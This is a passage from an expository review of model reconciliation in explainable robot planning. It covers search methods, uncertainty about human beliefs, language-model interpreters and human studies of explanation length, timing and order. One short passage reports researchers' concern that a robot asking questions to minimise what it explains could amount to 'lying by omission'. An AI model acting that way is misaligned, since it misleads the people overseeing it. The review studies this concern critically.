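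Sreedharan and Bercher tested both versions on 100 problems from four domains, alongside the hitting-set method and a plain search that tries all shorter messages first. Each human's model had five random errors in its starting state, including missing facts and false ones. Each method had 30 minutes per problem. The last column of the table shows in how many of the 20 groups of five problems each method had the lowest average time.

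| Method | Problems solved out of 100 | Fastest on average, out of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 100 | 10 |
| Stackelberg | 100 | 4 |
| Hitting sets | 70 | 5 |
| FOND | 18 | 1 |

The plain search did surprisingly well. In the largest problem group, it averaged about 50 seconds, while the Stackelberg method took 328. The shortest explanations averaged about two corrections overall, and Sreedharan and Bercher think the plain search was fast because it could find such short explanations before trying many messages. In BlocksWorld, where the explanations were longest, the plain search was slower than both the Stackelberg and hitting-set methods.

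Five differences allow only 32 possible messages, so the experiment can't show which method would cope best with more differences. The 2017 search became impractically slow on some problems with seven and ten. The experiment is still better evidence than the 2017 benchmarks that explanations can leave out some of the differences, because it includes false beliefs and covers more problems. On average, explanations contained two of the five differences.

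A program can save much more time when it can recognise irrelevant corrections without running a planner. Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, study models made of rules and of facts with probabilities attached. In their example, an AI system concludes that the ground is probably wet because it gives rain a probability of 0.7, but a person gives it only 0.3. The two disagree over which outcome has the more probable explanation, and the paper proves that the answer depends only on which probabilities are above or below 0.5. A correction that moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.9 can't change the answer, so the program can skip it.

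In one set of tests with 20 facts and ten rules, ignoring such corrections cut the average search time from 4.4 seconds to 0.035. With 1,000 facts, 500 rules and a harder kind of disagreement, only a greedy version of the search succeeded, taking between 0.9 and 19 seconds. The greedy version doesn't guarantee the lowest cost, but it came very close to the best answer in smaller tests where the researchers could compute it. These speeds don't apply to a robot's plan, because planning has no equivalent of the 0.5 threshold.

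Tang and colleagues also questioned whether every correction should count equally. They asked people to choose between pairs of explanations and used the answers of 100 participants to estimate a weight for each type of change. The weights were 0.87 for adding a fact, 0.98 for changing a probability, 1.02 for adding a rule and 1.15 for deleting a rule. These are similar enough that counting corrections gives a reasonable approximation, at least for these models. Chakraborti and colleagues had already noted that their search would work with unequal weights.

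Besch and colleagues skip the search for their wheelchair-mounted arm and instead use a language model to predict, from the user's question, which difference is causing the confusion. The system can also answer questions unrelated to whether a plan is optimal. But this method doesn't guarantee that the answer is complete, or that a shorter one wouldn't have been enough.

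## When the robot must guess what the human believes

The methods for shortening an explanation compare the robot's model with the human's model, but the robot rarely knows the human's model exactly. If it is unsure what the commander believes, it cannot tell which corrections the commander needs, so to be safe it has to include some that the commander may already know. This can make the explanation long again.

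### How a few uncertain facts multiply

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) represents the robot's uncertainty about the human's model with an annotated model. The annotated model separates statements the robot is sure are in the human's model from those that might be, and gives each uncertain statement a probability. With *k* uncertain statements, there are 2ᵏ possible human models, which is 1,024 for ten statements and more than a million for twenty.

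Suppose the shopper in the milk errand is unsure about two of the flatmate's beliefs. There is a 90% chance that the flatmate thinks the park gate is open, and a 20% chance that they think a bus is running, which would let the shopper get the milk in 14 minutes. Both beliefs would be false. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each possible model.

| What the flatmate believes | Probability | Best plan in that model |
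|---|---|---|
| Gate open, bus running | 0.18 | Park, 12 minutes |
| Gate open, no bus | 0.72 | Park, 12 minutes |
| Gate locked, bus running | 0.02 | Bus, 14 minutes |
| Gate locked, no bus | 0.08 | Road, 17 minutes |

If the shopper says nothing, the chance that the road already looks best is only 0.08. Mentioning the locked gate raises it to 0.80, and adding that there is no bus raises it to 1. Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the robustness of an explanation E:

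R(E) = the sum of the probabilities of all possible models in which the plan is optimal after the corrections in E.

Only the message about both the gate and the bus is certain to work, but there is an 80% chance that the flatmate already knows there is no bus.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the uncertain facts as independent, which is doubtful when one message reports several of them. A commander who missed a radio report about the east wing probably doesn't know any of the facts in it.

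Uncertainty also makes the full difference longer, because the robot has to cover every fact the person might have wrong. The 2018 paper allows for a robot that knows only which actions the person might expect. That robot can treat every conceivable precondition and effect as uncertain, but to be safe, the difference it sends must then include its whole model and a denial of everything else the person might believe.

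### Sixteen models of one building

In the 2018 paper's rescue example, a robot at point P1 has to collect data at P5. It does not know whether the commander thinks that the path from P1 to P9 is clear, that the path from P4 to P5 is clear, that the robot can use its hands, or that it needs to use a hand to clear rubble. With these four unknowns, the commander could have any of 16 models.

The robot sends three corrections:

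- It cannot use its hands.
- Clearing a passage requires a usable hand.
- The path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

Together, the corrections about hands rule out any plan in which the robot clears a passage. The message settles three of the four uncertain facts and leaves two possible models, which differ only in the path from P4 to P5. The robot's plan is optimal in both. However, the commander already knew that clearing a passage requires a hand, so a third of the message was unnecessary.

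The proportion might be higher, because the paper's description of the scene is inconsistent. In it, the commander falsely believes that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, but the message she receives is that the path is unusable. If she already believed this, two of the three corrections were unnecessary. In a later version of the scene, she wrongly believes that the path is clear, which fits the message better.

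### One message for every possible model

An explanation with a robustness of 1 is called conformant. Sreedharan and colleagues find one by checking only two models. The easiest model contains every possible belief that would help the robot reach its goal, and the hardest contains every possible belief that would hinder it. If a program instead searched for a shortest explanation in each possible model separately, the results could disagree, and the number of searches would double with every uncertain fact.

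If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. Any plan that works in one of the possible models also works in the easiest, so if no plan is better than the robot's in the easiest model, none is better in any of them. In the errand, the easiest model has an open gate and a bus, and the hardest has neither. The road plan works in the hardest model from the start, but it becomes optimal in the easiest only after both corrections.

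With two possible models, this took about 11 seconds, the same as searching them separately. With 16, it took 292 seconds instead of 936. The program still has to establish that the plan is optimal in the easiest model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, some quantities, such as a battery's charge, change continuously. The paper notes that optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every such problem.

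A conformant explanation can also serve several people at once. In another version of the rescue, the robot has to collect tools from a worker inside the building. The commander and the worker share two mistakes about the paths, and the worker also thinks the path from P4 to P5 is blocked. One message with three corrections satisfies both, although the commander does not need the one about P4 to P5. A separate message to the commander would be shorter, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn that inconsistent explanations may confuse a team and make it trust the robot less.

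### Asking first

The robot can also ask the person what they believe before explaining its plan. A conditional explanation is a plan for this exchange, where each answer determines whether the robot asks another question, sends a correction or stops. In the rescue, the robot asks whether the commander knows that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed. If she does, the robot's plan is optimal in every model she might still hold, and no explanation is necessary.

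That question contains the correction, so a commander who answers "no" has just learned about the collapse. Asking whether the path is clear would not reveal the collapse, but the robot would then have to send the correction separately.

The program that plans these exchanges gives each question and correction a cost of 1. Suppose the robot can either send three corrections immediately or ask a question first. A "yes" would make the corrections unnecessary, but after a "no" it would still have to send all three. The standard search method adds up the costs of both answers, so asking costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and the program never asks. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore multiply the cost of the worse answer by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.4, the value in their tests, asking costs 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, which is less than the cost of 3 for sending the corrections immediately.

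This calculation doesn't account for how likely each answer is. If the commander had only a 10% chance of knowing about the collapse, asking first would take an average of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 items, so the robot would do better to send the three corrections without asking.

Sreedharan and colleagues also raise an ethical problem. A robot that asks questions to find out how little it needs to explain is exploiting what the person does not know, and they write that this could count as "lying by omission".

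Asking also relies on people judging their own knowledge accurately. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed users of an autonomous robot in a healthcare centre for five weeks. They found a notable mismatch between how well people thought they understood the robot and how accurate their mental models were. People can answer a question about one corridor more reliably than a question about how the robot works, so the robot should ask specific questions.

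### Guessing, then checking

The conformant and conditional searches can both be slow. An anytime search gives up the guarantee of a shortest message to get an answer sooner. As it goes, it makes assumptions about the beliefs the robot is unsure of, and it follows one line of corrections until the plan is optimal under those assumptions. The robot waits until then to ask the person whether the assumptions are right. If they are, it can send the explanation or keep looking for a shorter one. If not, the search rules out everything that conflicts with the person's answers and continues.

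Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three methods on 30 problems, ten each from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. They created each human's model by removing five random statements from the robot's, then made three statements uncertain, which gives eight possible models. The program checked its questions against the human's model, so no people took part. The table shows the results for the first BlocksWorld problem and the averages for all 30.

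| Method | Questions, problem 1 | Corrections, problem 1 | Seconds, problem 1 | Average questions | Average corrections | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 0 | 6 | 135 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Conditional | 3 | 5 | 141 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Anytime | 3 | 2 | 24 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

The researchers class three of the six conformant corrections in problem 1 as superfluous, and 51 of 112 across all the problems. These figures are upper limits on how much the person was told unnecessarily, because the researchers count every correction about an uncertain fact, whether or not the person already knew it.

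They sum up the results by saying that the conditional method "produces shorter explanations whenever possible". That is true if we count only the corrections. The conditional method sent fewer corrections than the conformant method in 17 problems and the same number in the other 13. If we also count the questions, the conditional exchange was longer in 19 problems, equal in seven and shorter in four. In problem 1, it took eight items, compared with six for the conformant message. A yes-or-no question may take less effort than a correction, but the tests did not measure effort.

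The 2018 paper's summary of the anytime method is also too harsh. It describes the method's explanations as longer, but across the paper's 15 problems they contained fewer corrections than the conditional ones in seven and more in six. In the larger set, counting questions as well as corrections, the anytime exchange was shorter than the conditional one in 13 problems and longer in 11. The anytime method always found its first explanation within 30 seconds, while each of the other methods took about half an hour on the slowest problem. But it has no protection against a bad guess, and on one BlocksWorld problem it sent nine corrections where a conformant message needed two.

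### Learning from the person's replies

The robot can also start with no estimate of the human's model. In the dialogue system by Ho and Tran, the robot first sends its plan without explanation. The person can accept the plan, name a step that seems impossible, offer a better plan, or reject corrections they do not need. The robot never repeats a rejected correction and always tries the shortest remaining proposal next.

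Ho and Tran tested this on 12 benchmark problems, with six kinds of model for the human. The exchanges took one to seven rounds, and longer explanations did not necessarily take more. One Rover problem required 41 corrections but only three rounds. The slowest run lasted more than an hour, and planning took all but four seconds of that. A second program played the human, so it could find an optimal plan and identify every redundant correction, which a real commander might not be able to do.

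*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) uses the person's replies to adjust the probabilities of the possible models. Its system, Persona, starts with all of them equally likely. For each argument in a conversation, it estimates the probability *p* that the person thinks the argument is true. The models that are consistent with the argument then share a total probability of *p*, and the others share 1 − *p*. In one example, two of eight models are consistent with an argument whose *p* is 0.67. Each of the two rises from 0.125 to 0.335, and each of the other six falls to 0.055. Persona also fits a curve to each person, because people differ in how they express confidence.

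Tang and colleagues analysed conversations in which 184 people each argued with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. Participants chose their arguments from a menu and ranked four possible views after each round. In rounds two to four, Persona predicted these rankings better than a version without the personal curve, but it was not significantly better in round five (*p* = 0.43). Persona works on logical formulas, and the researchers left translation to and from ordinary language for later work.

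### Language models as interpreters

Large language models can do that translation. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) uses one to turn what teammates say into evidence for a separate planner, which decides who does what.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a similar combination for settling disagreements between a person and a robot. The person interrupts the robot to correct it, and a language model identifies the facts behind the disagreement. Either side may then have to change its model. The paper proposes a study with people but reports no results, so it offers a design but no evidence that the method works.

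Besch and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind for their wheelchair-mounted arm. From the user's question, a language model picks out the action and the object. It then compares them with the robot's records in four steps and stops at the first mismatch:

1. It checks whether the robot knows that type of object. If someone asks about a pineapple, the robot may reply that it does not recognise pineapples.
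2. It checks whether the action is already possible. If so, the robot tells the user that it can do it.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object. The robot may know about mugs in general but have no purple mug in its current record of the room.
4. It checks whether an unmet precondition is blocking the action. The robot may have to grasp a bottle before it can pour. If nothing is blocking the action, the robot explains that it has not learned how to do it.

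The program works from the user's question, so it does not have to consider every model the user might hold. But it gets no information about false beliefs that the user does not mention.

The researchers tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times on a simulated copy of the robot. In every run, it correctly explained whether an object was missing from the robot's records. It correctly identified unmet preconditions in 78.8% of runs and correctly suggested how to recover, such as how to move the wheelchair for a better view, in 78.1%. These figures average the judgements of one researcher and the same small language model that had produced the answers. The two judges agreed closely.

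Some errors came from the names in the robot's records. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", its product name, and the language model sometimes misinterpreted this as an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy for preconditions to 92.4%. In an early trial, the system incorrectly detected a "greenish mug" because there was a green apple in the room. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

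Inferring beliefs from a whole conversation is harder, because people do not say everything they think. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested this on six recorded searches. In each, one person searched an area while a director elsewhere, who had an incomplete map, gave instructions over an audio link. Three language models read the transcripts and recorded each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after each of 1,142 utterances. Human annotators did the same, first from the transcripts alone and then with video to produce reference answers.

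Across the six searches, the language models recorded between 446 and 1,510 items that the reference answers neither confirmed nor contradicted, while the humans working from transcripts recorded 233. But the humans had 958 contradictions, more than the language models' 181 to 931. These counts are rough because language models also compared the items with the reference answers. When the researchers checked one dialogue, those comparisons were right only 52% of the time for the human annotations and 73% to 88% of the time for the language models' annotations. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

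The language models' errors clustered around spatial references and garbled speech, both of which would be common in a rescue team's radio conversations about corridors. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) propose a framework for identifying four types of mismatch between teammates from their dialogue, because experts usually make such assessments afterwards, too late to help the team.

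A language model may also resolve a disagreement by inventing a plausible explanation. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on explaining how two apparently contradictory statements could be compatible, and found that longer reasoning was associated with less success. Those explanations only had to make the statements compatible, whereas a robot's corrections must also match its own model. A program can enforce this by checking each sentence against the robot's records before sending it.

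### Robots with no list of facts

A robot controlled by a learned network may have no such records, because its knowledge is spread across numerical weights that contain no readable statement that moving requires a tucked arm. The commander has no matching set of weights to compare with the robot's, so the robot could not compute the difference even if it knew exactly what she believed. Sending her its billions of weights would not explain anything either.

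One remedy is to keep readable records alongside the network. The wheelchair-mounted arm uses learned networks to interpret images and language, but its explanations come from its object lists and action rules. When Besch and colleagues instead gave a vision-language model the camera image and a general description of the robot, without those records, it was considerably less accurate in every test. An image can show that a drawer is closed, but not that the robot has recorded it as open. The records help only if they affect what the robot does, and here they determine which actions it offers. If a network chose the actions without using the records, an explanation based on them might describe the room accurately but give the wrong reason for the robot's behaviour.

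Sreedharan and colleagues describe another approach, in which the robot learns from interactions which explanations work, without an explicit model of what the person believes. The robot still needs a set of understandable statements to choose from.

Researchers can also design the network to be easier to interpret. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) presents a layered neural network that decides whom a robot should address in a group and what kind of remark it should make. To test the network's explanations, the researchers showed people videos of the robot with an explanation of what it did. They then showed an explanation of the robot's next decision, with the choice hidden, and asked people to guess whom it would address and what it would say. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test for language models, in which participants guess a model's answer to a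 yes-or-no question, first without its explanation and then with it.

These tests don't require a list of facts from either side, but they measure whether people can predict a decision, not whether they can see why it was the best one. A flatmate who has noticed that the shopper always takes the road can predict the route every time and still think it wastes five minutes.

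## Testing messages on people: length, timing and order

Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a set of corrections that a robot's route is the best one. They ran two studies on the same 12 maps of a damaged building. In Study 1 people wrote explanations, and in Study 2 other people received explanations. Both studies are reported in the 2018 preprint, the 2019 paper and a 2021 journal manuscript with Sreedharan as first author.

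### Explaining a route to a teammate

In Study 1, participants took the robot's place. Each saw the true map with a planned route on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. Rubble blocked some paths, and the two maps showed it in different places. Participants had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route would work and that no better one existed. Chakraborti and colleagues recruited students through a departmental email and paid them $10 each. They excluded five who had misread the instructions, leaving 22 who each explained 12 routes.

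Twelve of the 22 participants could send as much as they liked. The other ten had the same task but were told to use as little information as they thought sufficient. The researchers expected both groups to leave out details irrelevant to the route, making their explanations more like MCEs (the shortest complete explanations) than full lists of differences. Miller's conclusion that complete explanations place too great a cognitive burden on people supported this expectation, although he had in mind the endless causes of an event, not a finite list of differences between two floor plans.

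The researchers compared each explanation with those their programs would have produced. The 12 people who were free to explain as they chose mostly sent the full difference, and the 10 people asked to be brief mostly sent MCEs. In both groups, few explanations fell outside the types the researchers had defined, and people strongly preferred complete explanations to PPEs, which correct only the actions in the plan.

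The free group's choice contradicted the hypothesis, and the 2019 paper reports that participants "did not care to minimize size of explanations". Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this was because the full differences weren't very long and nobody was short of time. Marking every difference may also have been easier than deciding which ones mattered.

The brief group's result is weaker evidence than the researchers' summary suggests. They write that people produced MCEs when their communication was "explicitly restricted", but they set no limit and only asked ten people to be brief, which most were. The result shows that people can usually find a shortest explanation on a small map when asked, but not that they would choose to do so over a poor radio link.

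The set-up also encouraged people to explain by correcting the map, because the researchers had first shown everyone how to annotate one. Participants largely agreed that map changes were necessary but were less sure that the changes were sufficient, and the brief group was less confident than the free group. Many in the free group added written notes. Some compared the route with a particular alternative, and some worked out the costs of both.

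Others left out corrections that the teammate could pick up by watching. Someone who sees the robot drive through a passage they thought was blocked can conclude that it is clear. A robot may therefore need a shorter message to explain a route it has already finished than to ask for approval in advance.

### Judging a route after an explanation

In Study 2, 27 people played the commander. On each map, they saw the outdated floor plan, asked for the robot's route, and decided whether the route was the best one or just one that worked. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, and if that didn't help, they could pass.

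| Choice | Points |
|---|---|
| Judging the route correctly | +50 |
| Judging it incorrectly | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a route the robot could not follow | −400 |

No route in the set was impossible. The researchers announced the 400-point penalty only to discourage people from gambling on routes they didn't understand. Participants received $10, plus a score-based bonus of up to $10.

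Under these rules, asking for an explanation carried a small penalty of five points. A correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by just over 7 percentage points (5 ÷ 70). Someone who asked on all 12 maps and judged every route correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540, exactly enough for the top bonus. The penalty was the same whatever the explanation's length, so the scoring gave nobody a reason to prefer a short one.

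On at least six of the maps, the robot proposed its own best route. If the participant asked for an explanation, the program randomly chose an MCE, a PPE or the full difference, and showed the corrections on the participant's map. On the other maps, the robot could propose a route closer to what the participant expected, which needed less explanation or none.

Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, whichever type they received. The researchers chart accuracy for each type, but in the text they give no percentages and write only that people were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". They report no disadvantage for the full difference, but also no statistical comparison between it and MCEs, the comparison most relevant to their objection to the full difference.

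After an MCE or a full difference, the correct answer was always that the route was the best one. A participant who trusted every explained route would have got all of these right without reading the corrections. The PPEs provide better evidence that people were reading. On some maps (four according to one passage, five according to another), the PPE showed that the route worked but not that it was the best. The researchers counted the cautious answer as correct there, and people mostly gave it.

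But the route on those maps was the robot's best. A commander who reasoned well from the PPE would have underrated it and might have told the robot to go another way.

In theory, people should ask for an explanation whenever a route looks worse than another on their own map, and never when it looks best. In practice, they asked about 60% of the time when the route looked worse and about a third of the time when it looked best. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the roughly 40% of cases where people didn't ask when they should have mainly to the limits of human inference. They found no clear trend of people asking less as their trust in the robot grew. According to the 2018 preprint, people seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked much more readily than the other, so an average rate doesn't describe either group well.

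The counts behind these rates don't match the size of the study. The preprint lists 382 routes that needed an explanation, 25 compromise routes and 40 that matched the participant's map, or 447 in total, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would make only 324 judgements. If the figure of 40 is right, "a third" is about 13 requests. The 2019 paper reports the same rates without the counts.

All the accuracy results come from people who asked for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues defend this in the 2021 manuscript by arguing that people who didn't ask may have had a different picture of the building in mind from the one on the screen. The program chose the type of message at random after each request, so the comparison between types is fair, but it doesn't apply to people who wouldn't have asked.

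### What the map studies say about overload

Sending the full difference did no visible harm at the sizes tested. People who were free to choose what to send chose to send it, and people who received it generally judged the route correctly. Most participants in Study 2 also called the explanations helpful and easy to understand, although the questionnaire didn't separate long messages from short ones.

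However, the conditions were easy for participants. The MCEs averaged only 2.5 corrections, and the researchers describe the full differences as "not too large" without giving their length. The map showed the corrections, so participants didn't have to apply them themselves. Participants had no other job to do, Study 1 had no time limit, and the scoring in Study 2 didn't reward speed. Neither study measured workload or situational awareness, so the results wouldn't show whether a participant had to work harder to reach the same answer from a full difference.

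Sreedharan and colleagues' 2024 book mentions a 2021 experiment on whether abstraction, which removes whole kinds of detail from a model, reduces cognitive load. More often, researchers infer load from an explanation's length. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, shows that one type of explanation is shorter and says it should therefore be less demanding. It then tests whether these explanations are effective and whether people prefer them.

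The most direct evidence that more information means more load comes from a different kind of explanation. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, explained reward functions, the rules that tell an artificial agent how good each situation is. They simplified each function by grouping situations together, and used a formula to set the amount of detail. The formula looks for the grouping that maximises

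*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β × *I*(*X*; *Z*).

Here *X* is the full description of a situation, *Y* is its reward and *Z* is the group it falls into. The first term is the number of bits the explanation gives about the reward, and the second is the number of bits of detail it keeps. A larger β produces a coarser explanation.

In two tasks, one about moving around a grid and one about collecting coloured samples, people reported higher workload on the NASA-TLX when explanations kept more detail, and understood less when explanations predicted the reward less accurately. Cutting detail therefore reduces effort, but cutting too much also reduces understanding.

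These are correlations, and they don't show how much load it takes to impair a decision. Sanneman and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether explanations in general reduce workload, increase it or make little difference. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations reported a lower load than people who received none, and took no longer over the task. Load might therefore fall with the first few corrections, which clear up the confusion, and rise again with the rest.

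### Explaining a plan as it unfolds

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 manuscript that they worked mostly on the content of explanations and much less on how to deliver them. Another group at Arizona State University studied delivery. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues proposed that a robot break its explanation into parts and send each one when it becomes relevant.

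In one example, a voice assistant helps a man called Mark on a morning when several things have gone wrong. It tells him about the missing coffee beans when he is about to make coffee and about the broken car when he needs to call a taxi, rather than listing all the problems when he wakes up.

To do this with a plan, the program finds the first step where the plan the person expects differs from the robot's, and sends enough corrections to make the two match at that step. Then it looks for the next difference. The researchers built three versions. The strictest keeps the whole plan so far consistent with what the person expects, so that a later correction never gives the person reason to doubt an earlier action. Another considers only the next action, assuming that busy people don't look back at earlier ones. The most lenient accepts the robot's plan so far if at least one equally good plan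 would begin the same way.

They tested these versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover and marked each of its 30 actions as questionable or not. The instructions deliberately left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera before taking a picture. Two of the 30 actions were random and deserved to be questioned. Participants were also given three spatial puzzles as a second task, and everyone had 30 minutes.

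The researchers recruited 30 people for each of five groups and analysed the results of 94 of them. Two groups received an ordinary explanation of five corrections. One group received them all at once, and the other received them one at a time, spread evenly over the plan.

| Delivery | People | Corrections in total | Corrections per message | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
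| All at once, before the start | 19 | 5 | 5 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Split up and spread evenly | 19 | 5 | 1 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Timed to keep the whole plan so far consistent | 20 | 6 | 1.5 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Timed to the next action only | 18 | 5 | 1.25 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Timed, accepting any equally good plan | 18 | 3 | 1 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People who received timed messages judged the actions more accurately than the other two groups (*p* < 0.001) and reported a lower workload (*p* = 0.0068). The three timed methods didn't differ significantly on any measure.

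The clearest comparison is between the group that received five corrections all at the start and the group that received five timed to the next action, because the number was the same. The group whose messages kept the whole plan consistent received six and still did better than the group that received five at the start, so in this task a slightly longer explanation worked better when it arrived at the right moments.

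People who received the corrections one at a time but at arbitrary moments were less accurate than those who received them all at once (*p* = 0.043), and they questioned more actions (*p* = 0.028). A robot that splits a long message just to make it look shorter could therefore do worse than one that sends it whole.

Several features of the experiment weaken this evidence. Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded 56 of the 150 people for failing to spot the two random actions. An overloaded supervisor would also lose track of the rover, so excluding these people may have hidden the worst effects of overload, although similar numbers were excluded from every group. A message sent right before an odd-looking action also suggests that the robot meant to do it, so people may have stopped questioning such actions without understanding them any better.

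The five-correction explanation was also longer than necessary. The most lenient method made the rover's plan optimal with three corrections, so a true MCE would have at most three. The program that built the longer explanation seems to have kept adding corrections until the planner returned the rover's exact plan, even if that plan already tied for best. The lenient method's good results could therefore come from its length, its timing or both. Because no group received a full difference, we can't tell from the experiment how much timing would help with a very long message.

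Timed explanations help a supervisor who watches a robot work, but a commander who has to approve a route before the robot sets off needs the reasons for the later steps by then.

### Putting the corrections in order

If all the corrections must arrive before the decision, the robot can still choose their order. In Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, the idea is that a listener replans after each new fact, so a good order keeps those changes of plan small. Their program looks for the order that minimises

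ρ(*M*₀, *M*₁) + ρ(*M*₁, *M*₂) + … + ρ(*M*ₙ₋₁, *M*ₙ),

where *M*ᵢ is the listener's model after *i* corrections and ρ measures how much the best plan changes from one model to the next. One version of ρ counts the edits needed to turn the old plan into the new one.

The order of Fetch's three corrections changes how many times the person edits the plan they expect. If they first learn that moving requires a tucked arm, they add a tuck. If they then learn that tucking also makes the robot crouch, and finally that moving requires a crouch, the plan stays the same, so they make one edit in total. If they instead start with the crouching rule, they add a crouch. They add a tuck when they learn the tucked-arm rule, and remove the crouch when they learn that tucking also makes the robot crouch. They reach the same plan after three edits.

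Zhang and Zakershahrak left tests with people for future work. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) began by learning which order people preferred. They asked participants to guide someone out of an office building after an earthquake by reporting hazards one at a time. A program trained on some of these explanations correctly predicted 23 of 27 others.

They repeated the exercise with a maze-like map of a damaged nuclear plant, where the hazards were more alike. The program gave heavy weight to how much each fact changed the listener's plan (0.44 and 0.46 on two measures) and almost none to how much it changed the plan's cost (0.04). The researchers conclude that people replan while they listen. But the hazards' positions had weights of 0.35 to 0.41, so people also seem to have moved around the map from one hazard to the next.

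New participants then heard about the hazards in the learned order, a random order, or an order based on distance from the start, and had to find the way out. The weighted workload score excludes participants' ratings of their own performance.

| Order | People | Mental demand | Time pressure | Frustration | Weighted workload | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 27 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 25.9 | 41.9 | 26 (96%) |
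| Random | 48 | 63.1 | 62.0 | 34.0 | 52.5 | 41 (85%) |
| By distance | 12 | 57.4 | 69.9 | 43.9 | 58.4 | 8 (67%) |

Total workload was significantly lower with the learned order than with the others. Workload differed by ten points between messages that differed only in their order, which is evidence against treating length as a measure of load.

The difference in accuracy is less certain. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.25 for the learned order against the random one, and *p* ≈ 0.025 against the order by distance. The group sizes are a bigger worry. Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 163 people for this test but used only 87, after dropping anyone who failed a check question or needed more than four minutes. If the groups began equal, with about 54 people each, the learned-order group lost half its members, the random-order group about a tenth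 and the distance-order group more than three-quarters. Removing slow people from a study of mental effort is risky, especially when the groups shrink so unevenly.

### Which parts of a plan to announce first

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) studied a robot that announces its actions instead of correcting someone's model. Robots usually announce actions in the order they will perform them. Their program starts with the actions from which the listener would learn the most about the plan.

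The program chooses the announcement that most reduces −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the listener gives to the robot's true plan and goal. Suppose a robot could leave by any of three doors and the listener considers them equally likely. "I will exit from the bottom door" raises the probability of the correct door from one-third to 1, which reduces −log *P* by about 1.6 bits. "I will navigate to the central corridor" doesn't reduce it at all if every possible plan begins there.

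Ten people each saw 12 simulated warehouse scenes in which a robot was going to collect two objects and leave. They received the robot's plan one action at a time and tried to pick its goal from three options. With the most informative actions first, they were right 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half the plan when it was announced backwards and nearly all of it when it was announced forwards. On average, people recognised the goal significantly earlier with the informative order than with the forward order (*p* = 0.0014) or the backward one (*p* = 0.04).

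Ten is a small sample, and the researchers didn't measure workload. A listener can also know the robot's goal without knowing that its route is the best way to reach it, and a commander who assigned the goal already knows it. The result is still relevant to long messages, because a listener who might have to stop after two items will get far more from a message that puts the important ones first, even if the message is no shorter.

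### Overviews and pictures

*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for caution about delivering information in parts. The researchers built a chatbot that coached people for difficult conversations at work. It gave its advice a little at a time, which they expected to reduce cognitive load. They compared it with a general-purpose chatbot and a plain handbook in an experiment with 267 people, then interviewed 15.

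The handbook scored higher than both chatbots on how empowered people felt (*d* = −0.40, *p* < 0.01) and on usability (80.5 compared with 74.2, *p* < 0.05). In the interviews, people said they wanted an overview before the details. Duddu and colleagues conclude that splitting information up without an overview increased cognitive load, because people had to remember what the chatbot had covered and couldn't tell what was left. They say they inferred this load from the other results and didn't measure it. Apart from the overview, the handbook also differed from the chatbots in that readers could skim it and weren't having a conversation.

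Their explanation would still account for some of the rover results. They propose that splitting helps when each part makes sense by itself and the task proceeds in sequence, as a rover's plan does, but hurts when people have to move back and forth between parts. A commander comparing three corridors for two crews has to move back and forth, so a robot sending corrections in parts should probably keep the whole map visible to the commander.

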